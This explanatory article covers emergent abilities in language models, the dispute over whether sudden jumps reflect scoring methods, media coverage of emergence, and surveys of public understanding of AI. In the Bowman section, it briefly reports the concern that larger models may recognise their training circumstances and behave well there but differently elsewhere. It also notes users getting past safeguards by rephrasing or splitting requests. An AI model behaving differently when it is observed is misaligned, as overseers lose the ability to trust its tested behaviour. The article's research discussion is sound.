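# What the public understands about emergent abilities in AI, and whether it believes developers are in control

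## What emergence and developer control mean, and how beliefs about them are measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pick up most of their abilities during training rather than from code that programmers write, and developers sometimes learn of an ability only after a model has it. Researchers call this emergence, though they use the word in more than one sense and disagree about how much of it developers can foresee. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, pollsters have asked people without technical training what they think of AI, whether they trust the companies that build it, and whether governments should regulate it. Hardly any of these polls ask about emergence by name. Readers who want to infer public beliefs about emergence from these polls need to know what the technical terms mean, what control developers have over a model, and what survey answers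 are good evidence for.

### How a language model gets its abilities

Conventional software follows instructions that somebody wrote. A language model begins as a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, start at random values. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer has the model repeatedly predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text. When a prediction is off, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), produced by more than 100 independent experts, this process uses billions or trillions of examples and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

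In post-training, developers train the model further on examples they have picked. They reward it for answers that human raters prefer and, in mathematics and programming, for answers that a program can verify. They then add filters, web access and a chat window to turn the model into a product.

Developers can try to produce an ability through the data and rewards they choose, but they cannot program it in directly. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that trained models have learned that apples grow on trees and that the verb "bring" needs an object, although nobody told them either fact. Programmers write the learning procedure, which produces billions or trillions of numbers. An engineer can explain a car from its parts, but cannot work out what a model can do by looking at these numbers.

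Developers therefore find out what a finished model can do by testing it, for example with exam papers and programming problems. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) observes that a model accepts any text on any subject, so an ability may stay unknown until somebody tries the input that brings it out. CSET adds that a test can generally show that a model has an ability, but never that it lacks one. For instance, researchers discovered that models do much better at mathematical tasks if the user asks them to "think step by step". The improvement took no further training, so any test that left the phrase out had understated what the models could do.

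### Three meanings of emergence

In the broad sense, an emergent ability is any ability a model acquires in training without explicit programming, whether or not it appears suddenly. CSET says that emergence in this sense is the rule in deep learning, the family of methods behind language models. Examples include a model's grasp of English grammar and its ability to summarise a contract. Few researchers would dispute that models acquire abilities this way, and it is not alarming in itself.

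The narrower sense comes from a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them then at Google. They define an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, and that researchers could not have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) calls this the most used definition in the academic literature. Ganguli and colleagues give three-digit addition as an example. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters answered less than 1% of these problems correctly. A version with 13 billion parameters answered 8% correctly, and the full model, with 175 billion, answered 80% correctly.

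Jumps like that stood out because the overall progress of language models is so regular. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's training error from its size, its data and the computing power spent on it. The one in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has the form L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the error in predicting text and C is the computing power. Because b is negative, the error falls towards a minimum of c as computing power grows. OpenAI estimated a, b and c by fitting the curve to small models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and the curve predicted GPT-4's error accurately.

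How can the total be so smooth while a single skill leaps? Ganguli and colleagues compare it to weather, where a seasonal average is easier to forecast than a given day. The error is an average over an immense range of text, and three-digit addition is a sliver of that range. (Whether the leaps are real or come from all-or-nothing scoring is a matter of dispute.)

Neither scientific sense of emergence implies the everyday idea of a machine that acts on its own. The American television programme *60 Minutes* told its viewers that "some AI systems are teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have". CSET objects that no scientific definition of emergence ever included the claim that models teach themselves. Skills can surprise the people who build a model, but "teaching themselves" also suggests that the model took the initiative. GPT-3, for example, added numbers when a user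 asked it to. Conversely, companies now sell AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, and these act on their own because their developers built them to.

Some scientists prefer a stricter meaning. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) would reserve the word "emergence" for cases in which a system reorganises so that a new, shorter description predicts its behaviour, as fluid dynamics describes water without tracking its molecules. In their view, a surprising test score does not meet that standard, so a scientist may accept every test result about language models and still object to the word "emergent". The three looser meanings matter more for public opinion, because a person who agrees that "AI develops abilities on its own" could have any of them in mind.

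### Choosing, foreseeing and restraining

"Control" is also imprecise. A developer's control over a model consists of three separate powers: choosing what the model can do, foreseeing what it will be able to do, and restraining what it does. The history of models that write computer code shows that a developer can have some of these powers without the others.

GPT-3 could write simple programs from a short description. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to do so and discovered the ability while investigating the model. The ability was limited, and GPT-3 solved none of the problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems in which an answer counts only if the code passes its tests. OpenAI then set out to improve the ability by training a model called Codex on 159 gigabytes of Python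 code from public repositories. The largest version solved 28.8% of the problems at the first attempt, and further training on self-contained functions raised that to 37.7%. OpenAI developed this ability deliberately through its choice of training data, but it still did not specify how Codex should solve any given problem.

Later, before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI recorded forecasts of its pass rate on HumanEval, extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were close, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. This is an impressive result, but OpenAI already knew about the ability and had a test for it, and no method forecasts an ability that nobody has thought to measure. OpenAI also acknowledged that "certain capabilities remain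 hard to predict", citing a reasoning task on which larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that forecasts of pass rates on one benchmark were useful only when they were based on models with at least about a hundredth of the target model's computing power.

A developer can accurately forecast a model's coding skill without knowing whether it will write malicious software for a criminal who asks. That depends on training the model to refuse, and on filters and monitoring. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, these safeguards have improved, but users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Adapting a model for a narrow purpose doesn't guarantee that it will stay within that purpose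 either. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic they liked. Developers also cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them for anyone to download.

The powers affect one another, since it is hard to design a safeguard against an ability nobody knows exists. But a company that failed to foresee something may still be able to block it or withdraw the model, and many surprises end that way or do no harm. "Loss of control" means an extreme failure of restraint, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off an AI system, and a surprise alone does not show that this has happened.

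### Who answers a survey, and how

Evidence about public belief comes mostly from surveys, whose accuracy depends partly on how they recruit respondents. For a probability-based panel, the pollster draws home addresses or telephone numbers at random from a list that covers most of the population and invites the people there to join. An opt-in sample is made up of people who volunteer through advertisements or websites that pay for completed questionnaires. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) checked three of each kind against 28 facts known from government data, such as how many Americans receive food stamps. The probability panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Researchers can't run the same check on beliefs about AI because there are no official figures for them.

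Polls usually carry a margin of error. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American pollsters' professional association, gives the example of a governor with 58% approval in a sample and a margin of 3 points. The pollster can be fairly confident that between 55% and 61% of all adults approve, meaning that about 95 in 100 ranges calculated this way would contain the true figure. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p gives some answer, the margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With an even split, the margin is about 3 points for 1,000 people and 6.9 points for a subgroup of 200, so differences between, say, age groups in a single poll deserve some suspicion.

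The formula for the margin of sampling error assumes random selection. In an opt-in sample, nobody knows any person's chance of being included, and *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026) quotes AAPOR's judgement that reporting a margin of sampling error for such a sample "is misleading". Researchers who use these samples adjust them statistically instead. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that polled Americans about AI in April 2023, surveyed 2,444 people from the online platform Prolific and reweighted their answers to match the adult population on age, education, party and other traits. This adjustment is sensible, but it cannot add people who are never online. Gallup notes that opt-in web panels leave these people out altogether, and their views on AI probably differ from everyone else's.

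Some respondents agree with whatever statement they see, so even a perfect sample can give poor answers. In a Pew survey of 11,114 opt-in respondents, 7% answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions (Mercer 2026, *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*). On a similar measure in Pew's 2023 study, the share in probability panels was 1% to 2%. One in ten of Mercer's respondents claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used a social media platform that Pew had invented. In an earlier Pew survey, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

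Most of these are probably people clicking through for the reward, and questions like the space-station one identify many of them. When Pew removed everyone who failed such a question, the 7% fell to 1%. Sincere people can also lean towards agreement if a statement sounds reasonable and they have no settled view. So when a poll asks whether people agree that AI could slip from its makers' control, some of those who agree would have agreed just as readily with the opposite statement. It is better to show people both statements and ask them to choose. And if 8% of an opt-in sample report a startling belief about AI, it is quite possible that almost nobody holds it.

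A newer worry is that some survey respondents may be chatbots. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that filled in questionnaires as plausibly as a person. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a later study funded by Prolific. The study flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as likely machine-written, and about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, Amazon Mechanical Turk. Westwood replied that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and has not let outsiders examine its detector. For now, careless human respondents seem to be a bigger problem than chatbots.

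Made-up opinions are harder to screen out, because the people who give them are trying to cooperate. When asked about something they have never considered, many people form an answer on the spot, based on the question's wording or whatever they last saw on the subject. Rethink Priorities warned that the answers to its own AI questions might include such "pseudo-opinions". One sign of them is that results change with the phrasing. In a Monmouth University poll that described AI as computers that can think for themselves, 9% expected AI to do more good than harm. Rethink Priorities did not use that phrase and found 48%. The two polls also differed in date, sample and answer options, so the phrase may not explain the whole gap, but a gap this large is reason to be wary of quoting either figure alone.

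Familiar words can be ambiguous too. Rethink Priorities noted that people who say they are "concerned" that AI might end the human race could mean that they think it is likely, that they think it would be terrible, or that they worry about it a lot.

### Four things that polls run together

Questions about AI and control tend to mix knowledge of how AI works with belief that control is possible, trust that firms will exercise it, and the wish that they would.

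Questions about knowledge have right and wrong answers, but a right answer doesn't always show understanding. Someone who correctly says that AI models can acquire abilities their developers did not plan may understand training, or may be repeating something from a film. Belief that control is possible is a judgement about the technology. It should be divided into three judgements, because a person might think that developers can restrain their models but can't foresee what the models will do. Trust is a judgement about companies' competence, their honesty, and how they will act when safety slows them down against a competitor. The wish for control is a preference, which a person can hold without any view on whether control is feasible.

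These vary independently. An engineer may know exactly how training works, believe AI can be kept under control, and expect no company to pay for it. Her neighbour may know nothing about training and trust the companies completely. Both would probably agree that firms should keep their systems safe, so we learn very little about either of them from a poll that reports near-universal agreement with that statement. A question such as "How confident are you that companies can keep AI under control?" is ambiguous, because someone who answers "not at all" may mean that nobody could do it or that these companies won't.

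The difference matters most in polls about regulation. Rethink Priorities asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. One person might say yes because she thinks developers could control their models but won't unless forced to, and another because he thinks they have no idea what they are building. She might be content with inspections and fines, while he might want limits on which models anyone may train, but their answers are identical in the poll.

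## What researchers have found about emergent abilities, and how it was reported

The dispute over emergent abilities began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, in which Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gathered test results from several families of language models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. They plotted each model's score on a task against the computing power used to train it. On many tasks, scores stayed at the level of guessing as computing power increased, then rose steeply. GPT-3 began to do simple arithmetic at 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better on average than random guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

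Berti and colleagues count 137 emergent abilities in the paper's appendix, and *Emergence* (2025) reports that the paper has been cited more than 5,500 times. Much of what journalists later wrote about emergence goes back to the paper.

### What developers failed to foresee

In one case in the paper, GPT-3's developers mistook a lack of scale for a flaw in the model's design. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one worked example, GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at its full size of 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected the design was at fault and suggested training a different kind of model. Google then built PaLM, which had much the same design but 540 billion parameters, and it beat chance.

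Wei and colleagues also warned that the model size at which an ability appears depends on the quality of the training data and many other factors. Google researchers had found, for instance, that training a model on written instructions made it worse at new tasks if it had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and better if it had around 100 billion. Shortly afterwards, another team got the same benefit from smaller models of a different design. The size at which an ability appeared in one family of models therefore gives developers only a rough guide to when it will appear in the next.

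The work above concerns foresight, but *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) also covers the other two powers of control. Bowman considered the jumps alongside the scaling laws and concluded that a company paying for a larger model is "buying a mystery box". The company can forecast the model's average error and be fairly sure of getting valuable new skills, but it can't say which skills or how it should prepare for them. Professional forecasters with money at stake had also underestimated progress. Bowman's main example was GPT-3, whose ability to learn a practical task from a handful of examples in the prompt seems to have been discovered only after training. Researchers found out how much step-by-step reasoning helped it only several months after the public had begun using it.

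Dario Amodei, who was OpenAI's vice president of research and later co-founded Anthropic, gave a similar account at a conference, according to a report quoted in Matuschak's *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*. He recalled that OpenAI had not expected GPT-3 to speak Italian or write Python, and that it learned from a user's tweet that the model could build websites. He thought some abilities become apparent only once a million people have access to the model.

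Bowman thought developers had no reliable technique for choosing or restraining what a model does. Careful prompts, training on good examples and rewarding good answers produced useful results, but did not guarantee proper behaviour in every situation. In his view, larger models make the problem easier because they are better at grasping what their trainers want. They also make it harder because they are better at recognising the circumstances of their training, and so may behave well there and differently elsewhere. This argument was separate from his point about prediction and drew on different evidence. He was summarising other people's experiments in early 2023, and safeguards have improved since.

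### How the public heard about it in 2023

The best popular account of the early research was Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (March 2023). It opened with a question from BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks that researchers had assembled to test language models. The model had to name the film represented by a row of emojis. The simplest models wrote nonsense, one of medium complexity guessed *The Emoji Movie*, and the most complex one correctly answered *Finding Nemo*.

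Quanta reported that language models can produce "hundreds" of emergent abilities. Further down, the article reported sudden jumps on about 5% of the BIG-bench tasks, or roughly ten. The larger number uses a looser definition, which counts anything a big model can do and a small one can't, even if the ability appeared gradually. A reader could easily conclude that researchers had been surprised hundreds of times.

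Otherwise the article was careful. It mentioned that when the researchers turned the emoji question into a multiple-choice question, the leap became a more gradual rise. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, said the jumps might occur because larger models learn something fundamentally new, or just because they pick up statistical rules of thumb that smaller ones cannot. She said nobody knew which. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic described social bias that grew abruptly in larger models, and added that the bias shrank when researchers typed an instruction not to rely on stereotypes. This is a small but encouraging piece of evidence that developers can sometimes curb a behaviour they did not foresee, even without knowing how it arose.

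Later that month an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause giant experiments for six months. More than 1,000 technology leaders signed it, according to *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI. The letter warned of a race towards "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". This phrase mixes a claim about foresight ("unpredictable") with a claim about understanding ("black-box"), and does not address restraint. The proposed pause even assumes that companies keep a good deal of control, since it only works if a developer can decide not to train the next model.

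Television viewers heard a much stronger claim on 16 April 2023, when the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a report on Google (transcript: CBS News, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*). The correspondent Scott Pelley said that one Google program had "adapted, on its own" to a prompt in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, added that the program could translate "all of Bengali" after very little prompting in Bengali. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called AI a "black box" that people in the field do not fully understand.

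The program was PaLM, and its training data did include Bengali. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, pointed out on Twitter that Google's own paper put Bengali's share of the data at 0.026%, BuzzFeed News reported. A Google spokesman replied that the company had never said otherwise. He said that PaLM had learned to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but that Google had not trained it to translate or answer questions, and that it "learned these emergent capabilities on its own".

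Mitchell and the spokesman can both be right. Translation was an emergent ability in the broad sense, because Google had trained PaLM to continue text and the ability to translate came with it. But viewers had heard that a machine picked up a language it had not been trained on, which was false. To show emergence in the narrower sense, Google would have needed to compare PaLM with smaller versions of itself, and nobody on the programme did. As for control, Google had chosen the data without choosing the skill, which seems to have surprised the company. The Bengali story has no bearing on whether Google could restrain its models. On that subject, Pichai said in the same interview that Google was holding back more advanced versions of its chatbot Bard for further testing, and the programme noted that Bard had safety filters.

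The claim spread faster than the correction. Quartz repeated that the system had taught itself Bengali. On 21 April, five days after the broadcast, Asia News Network's *Google’s AI apparently learned Bangla without any training* (2023) carried the story from a newspaper in Dhaka, where many readers know the language. Virtualization Review (2023), a trade publication, credited the broadcast with bringing emergence to a mainstream audience of millions and referred its readers to the paper by Wei and colleagues, which it misdated by two years. CBS told The Daily Beast that the clip had shown PaLM rather than Bard, but its online transcript still includes the sentence about a language the program "was not trained to know".

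Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, thought the damage went beyond the factual error. She told BuzzFeed News that talk of mysterious emergent properties makes appropriate regulation harder because it shifts accountability from companies to the systems they sell. Signers of the pause letter drew nearly the opposite lesson, treating unpredictability as a reason to restrain companies. Both views are guesses about how an audience will respond, and only experiments on readers can test them.

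### Are the jumps in the models or in the marking?

Twelve days after the broadcast, three Stanford researchers argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) that most of the jumps came from how researchers mark the tests. They pointed out that the usual tests give no credit for an answer that is nearly right.

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. Suppose a correct answer has 10 tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is then p^10.

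| Chance that each token is right | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Between the second row and the third, the model goes from two mistakes per answer to one. That is steady progress, but the test score more than triples. A researcher who sees only the right-hand column will think the model has improved dramatically.

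Schaeffer and colleagues combined this with a scaling law. They assumed that a model with N parameters has an error of (N/N₀)^α on each token, where N₀ and α are constants and α is negative, so that the error shrinks as the model grows. The chance of getting one token right is then exp(−(N/N₀)^α), and the chance of getting k tokens right is exp(−k(N/N₀)^α). This chance rises smoothly with N, but on the kind of graph researchers normally draw, where each step along the bottom multiplies the model's size, the curve for a long answer stays near zero and then rises sharply. They concede that tokens are not independent of one another, and treat the formula as an approximation.

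Small tests can also hide a model's ability. A model in the first row of the table answers about one question in a thousand correctly, so on a test of 100 questions it will most likely score zero and look incapable. When the Stanford group wrote many more arithmetic questions, every GPT-3 model they tried did better than chance, including one with 350 million parameters.

The argument is different for multiple-choice tests, where the model has only one token to get right. It scores a point if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any other. With two options, a model that raises the probability of the correct one from 0.45 to 0.49 still scores zero, but scores a full point at 0.51. Another measure, the Brier score, takes the squared distance between that probability and 1. Across the same three probabilities, it falls gradually, from 0.30 to 0.26 to 0.24.

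To test the idea, Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3's answers to multiplication and addition problems in two ways. The share of fully correct answers jumped as model size increased, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. They then examined the emergent abilities that other researchers had claimed on BIG-bench and found that more than 92% appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving all-or-nothing marks for multiple choice. For LaMDA, switching from the multiple-choice rule to the Brier score removed the jumps. They also created "emergent abilities" in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough rule. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, according to its web page.

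Running the same arithmetic backwards converts GPT-3's scores of under 1%, 8% and 80% in three-digit addition into accuracy per digit. If each answer has four digits and each digit is one token, GPT-3 got at most 32%, then 53%, then 95% of the digits right. Accuracy per digit rose by more than 20 percentage points when the model roughly doubled in size, and by about 41 more when it grew thirteenfold. By this estimate, progress did not suddenly speed up at the largest size, and if anything each doubling brought a smaller gain. The calculation is rough, since some answers have only three digits and GPT-3's tokens do not always match single digits, but it suggests that the most famous example of emergence depends heavily on how the answers were scored.

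### What the argument did not settle

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this in their 2022 paper, where they acknowledged that counting only exact matches as correct could hide gradual gains. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that small models were getting better at predicting the right answer while their scores stayed near chance. They thought exact-match scoring did not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also appeared on tasks where the model only had to pick an option.

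Wei later replied more simply that only the right answer matters for a task like arithmetic, according to Quanta Magazine's 2024 article on the dispute, *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* That seems right for users, since an accountant has no use for a program that gets 53% of the digits right. Partial credit can also mislead. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong and scores well on the Stanford group's measure, although its answer is off by 7,000. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) likewise concludes that the dispute depends partly on what it means to have mastered a task, which no formula can decide.

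Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made the objection that matters most for developer control. She told Quanta that the paper does not explain how to predict which measures will show a jump, or when, and that "in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable". Schaeffer and colleagues drew their smooth curves through models that already existed. A developer who wants to know what the next model will do has to guess where the curve goes, and the mathematics that explains away the jumps also turns a small error in that guess into a large error in the predicted test score. In the table, if the developer expects the model to get each token right with probability 0.95 and the true figure is 0.99, the predicted score is wrong by 30 points. If the answer has 100 tokens, the developer predicts a score of 0.6% and the model gets 37%.

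Berti and colleagues also found weaknesses in the Stanford group's statistics. The group counted a result as emergent only if the gap between a model family's best and worst scores was more than 100 times the typical step from one model to the next. For four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the gap is only 8.5 times the typical step, though most people would call the last step a leap. The threshold therefore excludes many cases that Wei and colleagues would have counted, which weakens the finding that most scoring rules show no emergence at all.

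The Stanford HAI article of May 2023 mentioned none of these reservations. It said readers could perhaps put the worry about unpredictable abilities "to bed". It ended with Schaeffer saying that "we should be able to see it coming", referring to artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. The paper offers little support for this, because it looked back at how finished models had done on known tasks. Austin ML Journal Club's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* complains about a Vice headline that called the abilities "scary", a word that tends to turn the conversation to sentience and extinction, which the paper hardly discusses.

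Quanta's 2024 article did better. Its subtitle said that the abilities develop "gradually and predictably, depending on how you measure them", and the article included responses from Wei, Li and others. Scientific American also published a conversation in which a journalist named Musser took a sensible middle position, saying that one can always trace a model's response back to its training data, and that the interesting part is how models combine what is in that data. But in the spring of 2023, a casual reader could have come across two prominent sources that were wrong about how much developers can foresee. One said in April that AI systems teach themselves languages, and the other said in May that there was nothing to be surprised about.

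### Experiments since 2024

Later researchers have mostly turned from whether the jumps are real to what happens during training. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tested models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters repeatedly during training and compared them by training error rather than size. On MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese, models of every size scored at chance until their error fell below a certain level, and then their scores rose. The pattern remained when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing marks with two gentler measures, the Brier score and the probability of the right answer. This counts against Schaeffer and colleagues, at least for multiple choice, where they had said that such measures would make the jump disappear.

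Developers can forecast training error well, but it can fail as a signal of a model's abilities. Elhady and colleagues (2025), whose work Berti and colleagues describe, gave Meta's Llama 2 further training in Basque, Arabic and Indonesian. One version was trained only on the new language, and the other on a mixture with 20% English. The two ended up with almost the same error in the new language, yet their scores on multiple-choice tests differed by as much as seven points. In Basque, the mixed version's score jumped by eight points within 2,000 training steps, while the other's never showed a similar rise. Early in the extra training, before the gap appeared in the test scores, the version without English had lost much of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt. The developer's choice of data thus had a side effect on an ability that the data was not about, and the training error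 did not reveal it.

In another study in the survey, Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text and varied the share of biographies. Below a critical share, the model memorised almost none of them, even when each fact had appeared thousands of times. Above it, the model learned them. The change was sharp even when they measured it by prediction error, a smooth measure, and the critical share depended on the model's size. Developers' power to choose what a model learns therefore has thresholds too, since they can add material to the training data with almost no effect and then get a large effect from adding slightly more.

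Judging from the account in Berti and colleagues, the most interesting result of the past year is that the random weights a model starts with can affect whether it learns a task. Developers of very large models can rarely afford to repeat the training with different starting weights to test this. Zhao and colleagues (2026) used small models so that they could repeat the training many times. For each size, they trained 200 to 250 models on counting and addition problems, changing only the random starting weights. Near the size at which the ability appears, the runs split into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had failed. As the models got bigger, the share of successful runs rose smoothly. Someone who trained only one model at each size could have seen either a sudden jump or a gradual improvement, depending on chance.

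They found a similar split when they partly reset two of Alibaba's Qwen models and retrained them 80 times on a mixture containing exam questions. The split also appeared under a smooth measure, so harsh marking cannot be the cause. On this account, both sides of the 2023 argument were partly right, because individual models do make real leaps but the odds of a leap change gradually. This is awkward for a developer, which could know the odds of an ability without knowing whether the one model it can afford to train will have it. However, the models in the experiment were tiny by current standards, and it is not known whether the largest ones split in the same way.

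Sun and Wang (2025) analysed scores for 1,186 publicly available models on six tests and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. Gains continued up to a certain size (around 7 billion parameters on the easier tests and 84 billion on the harder ones) and then became erratic, and on three of the harder tests the largest models did worse. These results rule out a universal size at which language models acquire a given ability, which a regulator might otherwise look for. Sudden gains within individual model families, like those of GPT-3 and LaMDA in arithmetic, could still have occurred, because thousands of models from different makers, trained on different data, would produce a smooth average even if each family improved suddenly at a different size.

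After these experiments, the "mirage" argument can still explain many of the jumps reported in 2022, but not all of them. Textbooks do not yet fully reflect these findings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a text from October, introduces emergent abilities as ones that "appear suddenly", then cites Schaeffer and colleagues as contesting the suddenness.

### Can a developer forecast a particular skill?

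Under favourable conditions, researchers have forecast particular skills with some success. When OpenAI predicted GPT-4's coding scores, for instance, it already had a test of the skill and smaller models that showed some sign of it.

When small models show no sign of an ability, forecasters need more than the overall score. Wu and Lo (2024), whose work Berti and colleagues review, sorted exam questions by difficulty and drew a separate curve for each group. As models grew, their performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while their performance on easy questions rose, fell and rose again. Over a certain range the two trends cancelled out, so the overall score looked flat, and it jumped when both turned upwards. By extending the separate curves, Wu and Lo predicted the jump better than a standard method that used the overall score. But they relied on past results to sort the questions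 and locate the threshold for the jump, and most of their tests were multiple choice. It is unclear how well the method works on a new task.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single Capabilities Index. In a September 2026 data insight, it estimated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and its successor GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, close to what a straight line would have predicted.

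Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely, have followed a very different pattern. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best leading model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March. In July the foundation measured 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In September it reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, the software that passes the puzzles to a model and carries out its moves.

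The index showed nothing unusual over those six months. Like a model's overall error, it is an average and does not show what happens on any one task. Even the index has been less steady than its recent record suggests. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch calculated that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, so a straight-line forecast made in early 2024 would soon have been too low.

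The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is not emergence as Wei and colleagues defined it, though. The three models came from two companies and differed in far more than size, and developers had half a year to work on a test they knew about. Some of the rise may reflect developers' ability to choose what a model can do, rather than a failure to foresee it. The scores do show that results on a new kind of task can go from almost nothing to most of the available marks in about half a year while the broad trend hardly changes.

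They also raise the question of measurement again. On the day it published the 62.7% score, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that the same model, Astra, scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing which information stays available to the model. Anyone forecasting what a model will be able to do therefore has to guess what software its developer or a customer will later use with it.

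## How people think AI works: surveys and interviews

Researchers disagree about how suddenly a model's abilities appear, but they agree that the model learned those abilities from data. Many Americans do not share this understanding. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults how AI systems learn to write. Only 39% chose the best answer offered, that the systems "read huge amounts of text from books, websites, and articles". Another 33% thought programmers had written down rules for writing, and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions.

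Searchlight's own report was mostly about attitudes to AI, but the institute released its full dataset, and *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) used it to analyze the knowledge questions. 86% of respondents correctly said that chatbots write and answer questions in text, while 5% thought they mainly play video games. Far fewer could say how chatbots produce their answers.

### Databases, scripts and written rules

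Searchlight also asked what a chatbot is doing when it responds to a question. The table below gives the shares Mishra reports. The last column is an inference, which the survey did not test, about how someone who holds each view would have to understand an unplanned ability.

| What the chatbot does | Chosen by | What an unplanned ability would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% | An entry somebody added |
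| Guesses which words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% | Possibly something it picked up in training |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% | A line somebody wrote |
| Relays an answer that a human in the background writes | 6% | That human's own skill |

The 72% who gave a wrong answer chose an explanation in which people put every ability into the system. Suppose one of them hears that Google's PaLM could translate Bengali although Google had not trained it to translate. She will probably conclude that somebody at Google loaded a Bengali dictionary if she pictures a database, or want to know which programmer wrote the rules if she pictures written rules. Neither picture allows for what happened, which is that PaLM picked up the skill through practice at continuing text. If she then hears on television that nobody put the skill there, she may well decide that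 the machine chose to acquire it.

These pictures also imply that developers have a lot of control. A company that wrote the rules has chosen every ability and can stop an unwanted behaviour by deleting a rule. It can mostly foresee what the program will do, although long lists of rules can interact in ways their writers miss. Someone who believes this and still distrusts AI companies presumably doubts their motives or care, not their technical power. But it would be rash to assume that 72% of Americans have reasoned this far, because choosing one of four answers takes a few seconds and many respondents may never have thought about the question before.

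Some of the wrong answers accurately describe older software. A script for participants in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) explains that programmers wrote strict rules for earlier chatbots. Mishra found that older people tended to choose the answer about written rules, while Generation Z most often gave the correct answer. Someone who learned about computers in the 1980s may be remembering how software worked then.

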